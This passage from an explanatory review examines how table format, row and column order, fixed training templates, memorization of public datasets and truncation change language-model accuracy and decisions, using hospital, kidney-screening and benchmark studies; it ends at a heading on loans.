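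Some of the shuffles may also have removed information. Dong and colleagues excluded questions that depend on order by searching for words such as "first", "last" and "top" and checking the matches by hand. They found no such questions in TATQA. But financial tables often contain a heading such as "Current assets" followed by the items that belong to it, and shuffling the rows separates them. A question about current assets can depend on that order without containing any word about it. If many TATQA tables have this structure, part of GPT-4o's large drop on that dataset comes from lost information rather than format sensitivity.

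The figures for the worst of 20 orders can exaggerate the effect of order, because a random error in any of the 20 attempts counts as a wrong answer. If a model answered wrongly 2% of the time regardless of order, it would get about a third of the questions wrong at least once in 20 attempts. That would be enough to produce a drop like GPT-4o's, from 0.95 to 0.65. Asking each question 20 times with the original table would show how much of the drop is due to chance. The results for a single random order don't have this problem, because random errors are just as likely with the original table.

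### Why columns can matter more than rows

Reordering the columns usually did more harm than reordering the rows. On TATQA, reversing the rows lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.96 to 0.95, while reversing the columns lowered it to 0.78. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.49 to 0.43 when Dong and colleagues limited their search to row order, and to 0.28 when they limited it to column order.

They suggest that column changes do more harm because tables are written row by row. Moving our patient to another row leaves her line of text intact, but moving the heart-rate column changes the order of values in every patient's line. If this explanation is right, row changes should do more harm than column changes when the same tables are written column by column, which would be easy to test. Convention could also contribute, since the names that identify each row usually come first, and reversing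 the columns moves them to the end of the line.

The pattern isn't universal. *RoTA* (2026) combines a language model with a separate encoder for the table's structure. Shuffling the rows in only the text version of each table lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 60.1%, and shuffling the columns lowered it to 60.3%. In Liu and colleagues' task, the order of the examples usually mattered more than that of the columns. Their text labeled each value with its variable's name, as in "X0 0.1269", so the model didn't need a value's position to identify its column.

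Reordering rows and columns together can also lower scores far more than the separate effects suggest. On FeTaQA, the search lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.02 when it reordered only rows, by 0.05 when it reordered only columns, and by 0.19 when it reordered both. Testing rows and columns separately could therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

### Steady accuracy, changing decisions

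In one test, column order had no detectable effect. In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) tried five random column orders on CASE-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model they had trained further on a large collection of real tables. Accuracy was 81.0% ± 0.2 on CARTE, a benchmark whose tables contain a lot of meaningful text, and ranged from 80.7% to 81.3%. On a second benchmark, TextTab, it was 86.0% ± 0.2. A statistical test found no significant difference between the five orders.

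However, CASE-12B only converts each row into a list of numbers, which the researchers compress to 32 and add to the original columns. A separate model built for tables, TabICLv2, then makes the final prediction. In another experiment, TabICLv2 reached 78.3% on CARTE with conventional text features and 80.8% with CASE-12B's numbers added. CASE-12B therefore added about 2.5 points, which limits how much accuracy a bad column order could remove. The result is reassuring for this combination of models, but it is weaker evidence about a language model that answers on its own.

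The test also compared only average scores. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, counted the individual predictions that changed. They tested three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and four *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One task was to classify 3,481 rows from ten public datasets, for example by predicting whether someone would donate blood again.

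Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15 to 23% of these classifications. The researchers also sent identical requests again to measure how often decisions changed by chance. One of the decision models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave the same decision every time, so chance can't explain why its decisions changed when the columns were reordered. For the open-weight models, resending changed 2 to 9% of decisions. The ordinary GPT-6 Luna varied more because the researchers ran it with some randomness, which makes it harder to tell how many of its changes came from column order.

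Accuracy changed much less. The researchers measured it with Macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every class equal weight. Across all the changes to the table's format and order, Macro-F1 varied by less than a point for some models and by up to 7 points for others.

Their explanation is that a new arrangement shifts a model's probabilities slightly, which changes only borderline decisions. Suppose a model gives our patient a 52% probability of needing intensive care and a sicker patient 95%. If a new column order lowers both by a few points, our patient's prediction changes to "no" while the other stays at "yes". Borderline predictions are right about as often as they are wrong, so the changes roughly cancel out in the average accuracy.

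Zhang, Ye and Zha checked this for the decision models by predicting flip rates from the gap between the two most probable answers. The predictions closely matched the observed rates. Among the quarter of row classifications in which each decision model was most confident, between 0.9% and 3.1% changed under any rewriting of the table, compared with about a third of all classifications.

This account fits the CASE-12B result, where decisions may have changed without affecting accuracy. It fits Dong and colleagues' results less well, because a small shift in either direction should not take GPT-4o from 0.95 to 0.78. A model that has to find an answer in a table may lose track of which value belongs where, which is a different kind of failure from changing its decision on a borderline case. The unusual arrangements and lost headings described above could also explain part of the difference.

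### Does attention explain the effect?

When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*, that partly determines how much the earlier token contributes. Researchers can read these weights directly in open models, which makes the weights a natural place to look for the cause of order effects.

Liu and colleagues measured how much attention Llama-3-8B gave each example in the prompt when making predictions, averaged over its 32 attention heads. Examples at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, giving a U-shaped curve. The same was true of variables within each example. When the researchers shuffled the variables, whichever ones landed at the ends received the extra attention. All ten variables come from the same distribution and their order carries no meaning, so nothing in the data justifies the difference.

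They call this a plausible partial explanation, but they did not measure whether variables at the ends had too much influence on the predicted number, which the explanation requires. The U shape also can't explain the effect of rounding, which left every variable in its place. With ten examples, rounding changed Llama-3-8B's error by 6.4%, slightly more than the 5.3% from shuffling the columns.

Dong and colleagues examined attention in a single example, in which the model had to find the Australian sports competition with the highest average attendance in a table. With the original table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly named the State of Origin series, which averaged 62,202. After the search rearranged the table, attention to that competition's name fell to less than a quarter of its previous level, and attention to its attendance figure to less than a third. Attention between the end of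 one row and the start of the next increased, although those cells are next to each other only in the text version of the table. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving the wrong evidence.

With the rearranged table, the model copied out most of the rows, garbled several numbers, wrote the correct attendance as "62.202", and ended by stating that the maximum was 62. It seems to have found the right row but failed to name the competition. Copying a whole table also requires attention to every part of it, so the longer answer may have caused the fall in attention to the correct cells, and that fall need not have caused the mistake.

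Researchers could directly test whether uneven attention causes the errors by evening out the attention weights across positions in an open model and checking whether its predictions become more consistent across different orders. Until someone does this, the attention patterns show only that the models treat positions differently.

Row and column order could matter even without uneven attention, because most models process each field using only the text before it. It is still unclear why this leads to large errors for some models and tasks but not others.

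### Newer models and models that write code

Many of the largest effects come from models that were small or old by 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. In Dong and colleagues' results, better models lost a smaller share of their score. On WTQ, a random order lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 43%, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5-14B and 18% for GPT-4o. The smallest model lost the least in absolute terms, but only because its score started at 0.14.

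*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026) reports a test of three Claude models on an equation-discovery task, in which they chose an action after receiving twelve rows of information. When the researchers shuffled the rows, Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, chose the same action in 68 of 72 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 53 and Haiku 4.5 in 51. These counts are at best a rough guide to the effect of order, because the test used only one new order per case and some choices might have changed on a rerun with the original order.

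Capable models can still be sensitive to order, as GPT-6 Luna Decisions shows. But Zhang, Ye and Zha ran the ordinary GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, the text that many models write to work through a problem before answering. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would depend less on order if it first wrote out which value belongs to which column.

Having the model write code is a clearer way to avoid the effects of order. A program that looks up the highest value in a column called "lactate" returns the same number wherever the column is. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, tools for running code on spreadsheets and CSV files. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and altered the files in twelve ways that should not affect the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 still got an average of 9.1% of the altered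 versions wrong, and GPT-5.5 got 13.2% wrong.

Shuffling rows and shuffling columns were among the least harmful changes. The most harmful was adding rows explicitly labeled as not being observations. The small losses from shuffling may be overestimates, because the researchers started with questions that a model had got right, and some of the later errors would probably have occurred if they had asked the same questions again without shuffling.

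Code helps less when the model has to notice something in the table before it can decide what to calculate. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 tables containing errors, such as missing or impossible values, that would affect the answer to a question. The models had to list the rows with errors, and succeeded only if they found all of them. The researchers moved those rows as a block to different places in the table without changing any values.

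When the models read the table directly, they did better with errors near the end than near the beginning. GPT-5 Mini found all the errors in 43.9% of tests when they were near the beginning and 60.6% when they were near the end. Qwen Plus improved from 61.1% to 72.8%, and MiniMax-M2.5 from 47.8% to 59.4%. Spacing the errors widely, instead of grouping them closely around the same average position, lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model.

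When the models could inspect the table with Python, all three still did better with errors near the end, but by a smaller margin. If a hospital uses such a model to calculate average lactate, the position of the lactate column should matter little, and the bigger risk is that the model will miss an impossible lactate value because of where that patient's row is.

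## How does training on a fixed template produce shortcuts?

If every training record follows the same template, a model can learn where each value sits instead of what its field is called, and score just as well in training. If some detail of the template also differs between positive and negative cases, the model can improve its training score by using that detail. Both points follow from how training works, but the evidence that language models come to rely on position is still indirect, and the main experiment has other plausible explanations. A model can also score well because it has memorized a public dataset, and changing the format can lower that score too.

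### The third value or the creatinine?

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on records with three fields, always in this order:

```
heart rate: 112, lactate: 1.4, creatinine: 2.6
```

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose the best available rule is to predict intensive care when creatinine is above 2.0. A model could apply this rule by finding the word "creatinine" and reading the number after it, or by ignoring the names and reading the third number. The table shows what happens with this patient if someone later moves creatinine to the front.

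| Order of fields | Reading by name | Reading by position |
|---|---|---|
| heart rate, lactate, creatinine | 2.6, predicts yes | 2.6, predicts yes |
| creatinine, heart rate, lactate | 2.6, predicts yes | 1.4, predicts no |

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, averaged over the n training records:

loss(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

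Here xᵢ is the text of record i, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's prediction. In the training order, both ways of reading give the same prediction for every record, so each term in the sum is the same for both. This holds for any number of training records and for any test set in the same order.

A few records in the other order hardly change this. Say that the creatinine rule is wrong for 10% of patients, and that applying the same cutoff to lactate is wrong for 40%. If a share q of the training records puts creatinine first, reading by position has an error rate of

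10% + q × 30%.

With one record in 100 in the new order, the error rate is 10.3%, so the model would gain little by learning the field names. With half the records in each order, the error rate is 25%. Even then, the model could learn the two layouts and read the first number whenever the text starts with "creatinine". Learning every layout gets harder as the number of orders grows, which is the argument for shuffling the fields at random during training. *TabXLLM* applies the same idea in reinforcement learning by using several column orders of each record.

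When two rules have the same loss, something other than the data determines which one a model learns. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A simple fully connected network learned the locations, and did no better than chance when the objects were moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut.

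Language models start with some tendency to use field names, as Hegselmann and colleagues found when they swapped the field names in T0's input. T0's recovery after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because each wrong name was always in the same place. T0 could have learned new meanings for the names or just learned to rely on position.

### When the template predicts the label

A model that finds creatinine by reading the third number in the record is at least using one of the patient's measurements. But if the template itself predicts the label, the model can do well without using any measurement.

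In the earlier example, 40% of patients need intensive care at the referral centre, which exports JSON, and 5% do at the local hospital, which exports lists. The usual penalty for classification is the *log loss*, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Across both hospitals, 22.5% of patients need intensive care, and a model that assigns everyone this probability has an average loss of 0.533. If it instead assigns 40% to records that open with a curly bracket and 5% to the rest, the loss falls to 0.436.

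Training therefore pushes the model towards using the bracket, whereas in the three-field example it doesn't push the model towards either names or positions. The bracket stays useful unless the measurements fully account for the difference between the hospitals.

The template can indicate the label even more directly. A bank might take its fraudulent transactions from an investigators' database that writes dates as 2026-03-04, and its ordinary ones from a payment system that writes 04/03/2026. The date format would then separate the two classes perfectly, so a model trained on this data could learn to rely on it and ignore the amounts. A language model that writes the serializations can create a similar cue, as GPT-3 did with the car records.

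More data from the same sources would not weaken these cues. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because systematic biases remain as the data grows. The bracket is also informative as long as the hospitals keep their software. If the local hospital switched to JSON, the rule would immediately raise its patients' predicted risk from 5% to 40%.

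### Fixed and shuffled fields

In *MOMATUNE*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) compared training on fixed and shuffled field orders. They used eight public datasets with 169,285 records on subjects such as particle physics, superconductors and the nutrients in food. All but one of the 340 fields are numerical.

Ordinary fine-tuning for prediction calculates the loss only on the answer. Lyu and colleagues added an earlier stage without labels, in which the model learns to predict every token of a record, including every number, from the tokens before it. In one version, they kept the fields in the dataset's order. In another, they wrote out each record in ten random orders, keeping each value with its field name.

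The researchers then cut off test records just after a field's name and had the model fill in the value, counting an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy across the eight datasets was 0.106 before training on the records, 0.401 after training with the fields in a fixed order, and 0.448 after training with the fields shuffled. Always answering with the field's median value would score 0.212.

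A model could do fairly well on this test by learning each field's typical value and ignoring the rest of the record. To check, Lyu and colleagues repeated the test on three datasets with *mismatched records*, which kept the field names, their order and the value to be filled in, but took all the other values from a different record. If a model ignores those other values, the swap should make no difference.

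| Training | Record's own values | Another record's values | Gain from own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| Fixed order | 0.338 | 0.171 | 0.167 |
| Shuffled orders | 0.463 | 0.193 | 0.271 |

Fixed-order training nearly tripled the gain, so the model had learned something about how fields relate to each other, and shuffling increased it further.

Training on ten versions of each record also means ten times as many updates, which could explain the improvement. Lyu and colleagues checked this with a 27-billion-parameter model on the same three datasets. Fixed-order training gave an accuracy of 0.476 at filling in values, and ten times as many updates on the fixed order gave 0.479. Training on shuffled orders for that many updates gave 0.613. The 0.003 gain from extra updates alone is smaller than the difference of about 0.008 between repeat runs of one configuration,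 so the extra updates did not cause the improvement.

Lyu and colleagues write that a fixed order encourages positional shortcuts. They inferred this from the gains and did not observe a model using the wrong field because of its position. The mismatched records can't reveal such a mistake because they change the values but leave each name in its usual place. A model that finds creatinine by its position would lose as much from the swap as a model that finds it by name.

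### Long records and short ones

The results for individual datasets suggest another explanation. These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracies at filling in values:

| Dataset | Fields | Fixed order | Shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 9 | 0.576 | 0.592 |
| Naval propulsion | 14 | 0.914 | 0.904 |
| CPU activity | 21 | 0.366 | 0.364 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 0.288 | 0.292 |
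| USDA FoodData | 49 | 0.288 | 0.358 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 0.214 | 0.318 |
| Superconductivity | 79 | 0.494 | 0.690 |
| YearPredictionMSD | 90 | 0.070 | 0.062 |

Shuffling made almost no difference on the four datasets with the fewest fields (an average of 0.538 compared with 0.536). Nearly all the improvement came from three datasets with long records, the same three that Lyu and colleagues used for the mismatched records and the 27-billion-parameter test.

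Record length matters because Lyu and colleagues cut off every training text at 512 tokens. In MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, only about 36 of the 50 fields fit. With a fixed order, the model never trained on the remaining fields, whereas shuffling brought different fields within the limit each time. The researchers acknowledge this and say their shuffling does not test whether a model is insensitive to order. Some of the benefit of shuffling may therefore come from training on more of each long record. Position could also matter more when there are more fields, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

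The test prompts kept the dataset's usual field order, and in that order a model that reads by position does as well as one that reads field names, as in the three-field example. The lack of a difference on the short datasets therefore doesn't show that the model was reading names.

The researchers came closest to direct evidence when they removed half the fields from MiniBooNE records. They kept the remaining fields in order, but most of them moved to new positions in the text. The researchers then predicted each record's label with a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal summaries of whole records. Fixed-order training raised the AUC on whole records from 0.936 to 0.955 but lowered it on half records from 0.694 to 0.584. Training on shuffled orders raised both, to 0.951 and 0.719.

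Fixed-order training could have made half records harder because the model learned to rely on the position of fields or on neighboring fields. Missing information can't explain the difference, since every version of the model lost the same fields. The model trained on shuffled orders also had more practice with partial records because of the token limit. A cleaner experiment would use complete records that fit within the limit, train on one order, and test on others.

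Shuffling can also make predictions worse. When Lyu and colleagues kept shuffling the fields during the final fine-tuning on labels, the average prediction score across the eight datasets fell from 0.753 to 0.741. This is unsurprising if the test records always list their fields in the usual order, because a field's position is then a reliable cue.

### The weight of a digit

Another weakness of training on numbers as text is that the standard loss for predicting tokens has no built-in penalty for the size of a numerical mistake. Changing 0.4271 to 0.5271 raises the value by 23.4%, while changing it to 0.4272 raises it by 0.0234%, but each edit replaces one token.

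Lyu and colleagues made edits like these to 200 MiniBooNE records and measured how far the model's internal summary of each record moved. Before training on records, changing the first digit moved the summary 2.1 times as far as changing the fourth. In seven models from several developers, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.1. Training with a fixed order raised it to 13.8, and training with shuffled orders raised it to 17.8, though the difference could be due to chance.

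A summary can be useful without matching the 1,000-fold difference in numerical effect. But a model that barely distinguishes a creatinine of 1.6 from one of 2.6 can improve more by using other regularities in the text, including its layout. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether poor separation of values leads to more reliance on layout.

### Learning how to answer

Fine-tuning also teaches a model what an answer should look like, which can account for much of an improvement that researchers attribute to understanding tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on about 4 million tables. The model did best on *quartile* questions, where it had to choose which of four ranges contains a number.

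On 26 datasets with quartile questions, Tabula-8B's accuracy was on average 34.0 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the Llama model underlying Tabula-8B on general instructions without any tables, and it beat the same baseline by only 5.6 points. When they added 10,000 examples of quartile questions from other datasets, the margin rose to 25.8 points, which closed 71% of the gap with Tabula-8B.

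They attribute this improvement to familiarity with the answer format. However, the added examples came from real tabular datasets, so they may also have taught the model something about the tasks. Repeating the experiment with the same questions but random answers would help separate the two explanations.

The rest of the gap all came from stock and financial data. On the other 14 datasets, Tabula-8B's advantage was 6.5 points and the comparison model's was 6.7. The stock questions have an obvious weakness, because the model predicts the range of a closing price from a record that includes the adjusted closing price, which is often nearly the same number. Gorla and Puduppully also found many of the test records in Tabula-8B's training data, with the closing price included.

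### Recognizing a public dataset

Public datasets usually circulate as CSV files, and the copies tend to have the same column names, column order and number of decimal places. A model trained on many copies may be able to recognize a row and reproduce its label. In a test, this can look like a format shortcut, because changing the format can interfere with recognition and lower the score. It isn't one, because the format itself need not predict anything.

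Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed four tests for memorized tables and applied them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model had to do one of the following:

- continue the file after its opening rows;
- produce the row that follows a passage from somewhere in the middle;
- fill in one nearly unique value, such as a name;
- give only the first token of the next row.

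Both models could continue the opening rows of all six datasets that were public before 2021. The other tests found evidence that the models had also memorized later rows of four of these datasets (Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris). The tests found no sign of memorization for five datasets that were newer or not freely available.

Bordt and colleagues then rewrote the datasets to see how much memorization had helped. One version changed digits slightly and altered names and ID numbers. A reworded version used different field names with the same meaning, rounded the numbers and no longer identified the dataset. The last version replaced the field names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the numbers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt.

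| Version | Titanic | Adult | Diabetes | Wine | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Slightly changed | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reworded | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Names removed, numbers rescaled | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Average accuracy fell by about 6 points between the original and reworded versions, and half of that fall came from Titanic alone. On the five unfamiliar datasets, the same changes made no significant difference. This contrast is the main evidence that memorization had raised the scores. The last version is weaker evidence about memorization because, like the experiments that masked column names, it also removes information the model could legitimately use.

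These models are now old, but newer work has found that exact copying is too strict a test. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues gave six models 250 attempts each at reproducing rows of Adult, and none succeeded. They then asked multiple-choice questions, such as which of five rows appears in the dataset. By their measure, all six models in the final comparison showed prior knowledge of Adult and Titanic, and most also showed it for Iris and a dataset of credit-card customers. They found no evidence of prior knowledge for four other public datasets.

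Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, and general knowledge may be enough for that. On the Titanic dataset, accuracy stayed fairly high even when they built artificial rows by drawing each column's values independently, so some of the models' success didn't depend on remembering real passengers. The study also doesn't measure how much prior knowledge raises scores on ordinary prediction tasks.

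Gorla and Puduppully had stronger evidence of exposure, because Tabula-8B's developers had published its training data. They found that it contained all 753 test rows, with labels, from a dataset on women's employment. One column was named "k618" in the training data and "kids618" in the test, so a search for identical text could have missed the match. Tabula-8B's accuracy on this dataset was 99.6%. Their search shows that the answers were available during training, but not how many of the correct predictions came from memory.

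### The template as part of the memory

Fine-tuning can also make a model memorize private records, and the template affects how easily someone can detect this. In a *membership inference* attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives to the record's tokens. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on half of a collection of tables and tried to distinguish that half from the rest. The table gives the highest AUC that any of three attacks achieved on Mistral 7B after three passes through the data.

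| Format | Wikipedia tables | California housing data |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Key-value list | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Markdown | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| HTML | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Sentences | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| JSON | 0.83 | 0.61 |

German and colleagues suggest that a model trained on HTML or JSON learns less about the values because it is also learning the tags and punctuation. With CSV, the AUC on the Wikipedia tables rose from 0.70 after one training pass to 0.98 after three.

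They also tried attacking Gemma-3 4B with tables in a different format from the one used in training. Averaged over the six formats, the attack's AUC was 0.85 when the formats matched and 0.69 when they didn't. Since chance is 0.5, changing the format removed about half of the attack's advantage over chance. The model had therefore memorized both details of the exact text and something about the tables that carried over to other formats.

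Memorization may also have affected the experiments on row and column order. The Wikipedia tables here come from WTQ, one of the datasets that Dong and colleagues shuffled. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities separated real WTQ tables from invented ones with an AUC of up to 0.72. This could mean the model trained on the original tables, which might give the original order an advantage. But GPT-4o mini wrote the invented tables, and they may have differed from the real ones in other ways that made them easy to tell apart.

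Rewriting a test set in a new format is therefore only a partial check for memorization. If the score drops, the model may no longer recognize records it memorized, or it may just handle the new format less well. Even if the score doesn't drop, the model may still be recalling some of the records.

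## Does the format change medical and lending decisions?

Format can change medical and lending predictions, but the effect varies widely in size. On long hospital records, four notations gave almost the same average results. In a screening test for kidney disease, switching from a list to sentences raised one small model's accuracy considerably and lowered another's by as much. A study of loan applications also found differences, but it tested so few applicants that many of these differences could be due to chance. All these comparisons used research data, and their average scores can hide changes to individual decisions.

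### From hospital events to a document

Our emergency patient has five fields, but real hospital records are far longer. EHRSHOT, a research dataset from Stanford's hospitals, covers 6,739 patients and 41.7 million events, or about 6,200 events per patient. An event might be a blood test, a prescription or a diagnosis, stored as a code. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, turned each patient's events into text as follows:

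1. Replace every code with its description, such as "Pulse rate".
2. Keep only the most recent event with each code, and add its value and unit if available.
3. Write one event per line, starting with the newest.
4. Cut the text off at 8,192 tokens, or roughly 32,000 characters.

A language model then converts the text into 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier makes predictions from them. Step 2 removes every earlier measurement, so the finished list can't show whether a patient's lactate is rising or falling.

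The researchers also designed a more elaborate document in Markdown. It begins with the patient's age and other personal details, followed by the last three values of 24 common measurements, each marked as low, normal or high. It then gives a summary of all visits and any events that don't belong to a visit, and ends with detailed accounts of the visits, newest first. The researchers used standard software to convert this document into JSON, YAML (which mostly uses indented names and values) and XML (which puts a tag before and after each value).

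The table shows AUCs for the 15 prediction tasks, which fall into four groups. "Hospital stay" covers long stays, readmission and transfer to intensive care.

| Format | Hospital stay | Lab results | New diagnoses | Chest X-rays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Markdown | 0.773 | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| JSON | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.764 |
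| YAML | 0.773 | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.761 |
| XML | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.759 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.025, far wider than the gaps between the averages. The column for new diagnoses is especially noisy because the test data for lupus and celiac disease contained only about 20 positive cases each.

The list differs from the other formats in content as well as notation, so its results don't show whether Markdown itself helps or hurts. Only the other four rows compare notations, and their averages differ by at most 0.005. When Hegselmann and colleagues changed the list's content by keeping the first event with each code instead of the most recent, its average fell from 0.769 to 0.721, about ten times the largest difference between notations.

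### A format effect or a truncation effect?

Even those four documents may not contain the same information, because a wordier notation fits less of a record into 8,192 tokens. Here is one measurement as a list item and in XML:

```
heart rate: 112
<heart_rate>112</heart_rate>
```

A measurement that takes 15 characters in a list takes 28 in XML. Ignoring line breaks, 32,000 characters would hold about 2,130 such measurements as a list but 1,140 in XML. If a patient had 1,500 measurements, the list would include them all, while the XML would leave out about 360. A lower score for XML could then be because the model handles XML badly or because about a quarter of the record was missing.

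Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of clinical content can vary between the formats, and suggest that XML's overhead explains its slightly lower average. The results by task partly support this. XML did as well as Markdown on lab results, which depend on measurements near the top of the document that truncation doesn't remove. Its whole disadvantage came from chest X-rays, which may depend more on details further down.

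But losing the end of a document doesn't necessarily hurt performance. With the plain list, the same model did best when the limit was 4,096 tokens, half the usual length. It also did best with only the last year of each patient's history. If old events matter so little, cutting them from the XML version should do little harm. Counting the events left in each format would help show whether the cuts hurt the XML version.

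A cleaner test of notation would select content that fits within the length limit even in the format that takes the most space, then write that same content in every format. When a limit cuts records short, the patients with the longest records lose information. These patients are often the sickest, and an average over all patients can understate the loss.

### Lists and sentences in kidney screening

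Truncation is not an issue with short records, such as those in a screening test. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) used data on 284 adults in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early-stage chronic kidney disease. They left out the two laboratory measures that define the disease and asked five models to identify who had it from other data, such as age, blood pressure history and anemia.

They wrote each record as a list and as sentences, following the templates from *TabLLM*. They also tried prompts written as a plain instruction and as a conversation, and compared using all 24 fields with using a smaller selection. The table shows some of the results when the model was given no labeled examples. The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people that the model classifies correctly, so giving everyone the same answer scores 0.50.

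| Model and prompt style | All fields, list | All fields, sentences | Selected fields, list | Selected fields, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-3-8B, instruction | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B, conversation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, conversation | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Neither sentences nor lists are reliably better. Sentences beat the list by 0.16 for Mistral with all fields, while the list beat sentences by 0.16 for Qwen with selected fields. The better template depended on how many fields the prompt included for GPT-4o-mini, and on the prompt style for Qwen.

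Some of these reversals may be due to chance. With 284 people, a balanced accuracy near 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so GPT-4o-mini's gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 are weak evidence of a real difference. The gaps of 0.16 are less likely to be due to chance. Kabir and Munira ran significance tests on the choice of fields, but not on the differences between templates.

A score of 0.50 also has two possible explanations. The model may have been unable to tell sick people from healthy ones, or it may have ranked them reasonably well but given nearly everyone a probability on the same side of the cutoff. A hospital could correct the second problem by moving the cutoff, but it would need labeled patients to know where to put it. Also reporting the AUC for each template would show which problem occurred.

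Rewriting records as sentences can also introduce mistakes. Kabir and Munira's illustration of the two templates has "History of diabetes: No" in the list but "The patient has diabetes" in the sentences. This is probably only a slip in the illustration, but in a working template it would reverse a fact for every patient covered.

### What counts as a narrative?

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) tested formats on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The task was to predict seven outcomes, including death in hospital, sepsis and readmission within 30 days. The researchers wrote each record, which had more than 260 fields, as CSV, JSON, LaTeX tables, sentences and what they call "narrative serialization".

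The best format differed among the four models Wang and colleagues tested. GPT-o3-mini did best with CSV. Qwen3-235b did best with JSON, which beat CSV by up to 0.064. Gemini-2-Flash did best with the narrative format, with an average AUC 0.051 higher than with CSV. The small Qwen3-8b did well with both JSON and the narrative format. Wang and colleagues conclude that CSV suits large proprietary models, JSON suits open models and narrative suits small models, but each of these generalizations rests on only one or two models.

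They explain the result for small models by saying that fluent text resembles what these models saw in training. But their example of the narrative format is a set of headings, such as one for laboratory results, each followed by a list of features, rather than fluent text. Their separate sentence format is much closer to prose, and its results were mixed. The headings and the pairing of names with values may have helped the small models more than any resemblance to a story.

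To find a patient's heart rate in the CSV version, a model may have to match the 200th value with the 200th column name. A small model failed at this kind of task in Ma and colleagues' 64-column tables. This could explain why two of the models did badly with CSV. GPT-o3-mini did well with CSV, which fits this explanation less well, but it is a reasoning model and may have been better at matching values with names.

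Changing the format would not have made these models the best choice for the task. On the older of the two sets of records, the best language model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.909 for XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data. For readmission, most of the language models scored below 0.5, so averages over all seven outcomes include some predictions that were no better than chance.

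Model size also seemed to matter in *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026), which studied a different task, listing a patient's current medications. Pator wrote the records of 200 synthetic patients in four formats and gave them to five open models. For Mistral-7B, a clinical narrative beat raw JSON by 19 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and invented drugs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, JSON was best, with an F1 of 99.56.

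Pator recommends narrative for models with up to 8 billion parameters and JSON for those with 70 billion or more. Only one of the five models was in the larger group, and its score with JSON was already close to the maximum. Kabir and Munira's results also count against a simple rule about size, because Qwen-3-8B did much better with a list than with sentences when the prompt was an instruction.

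Models missed drugs more often than they invented them in all 20 combinations of model and format. Someone checking the output can compare an invented drug with the record, but has to search the whole record to notice a missing one.

### Loans in three countries

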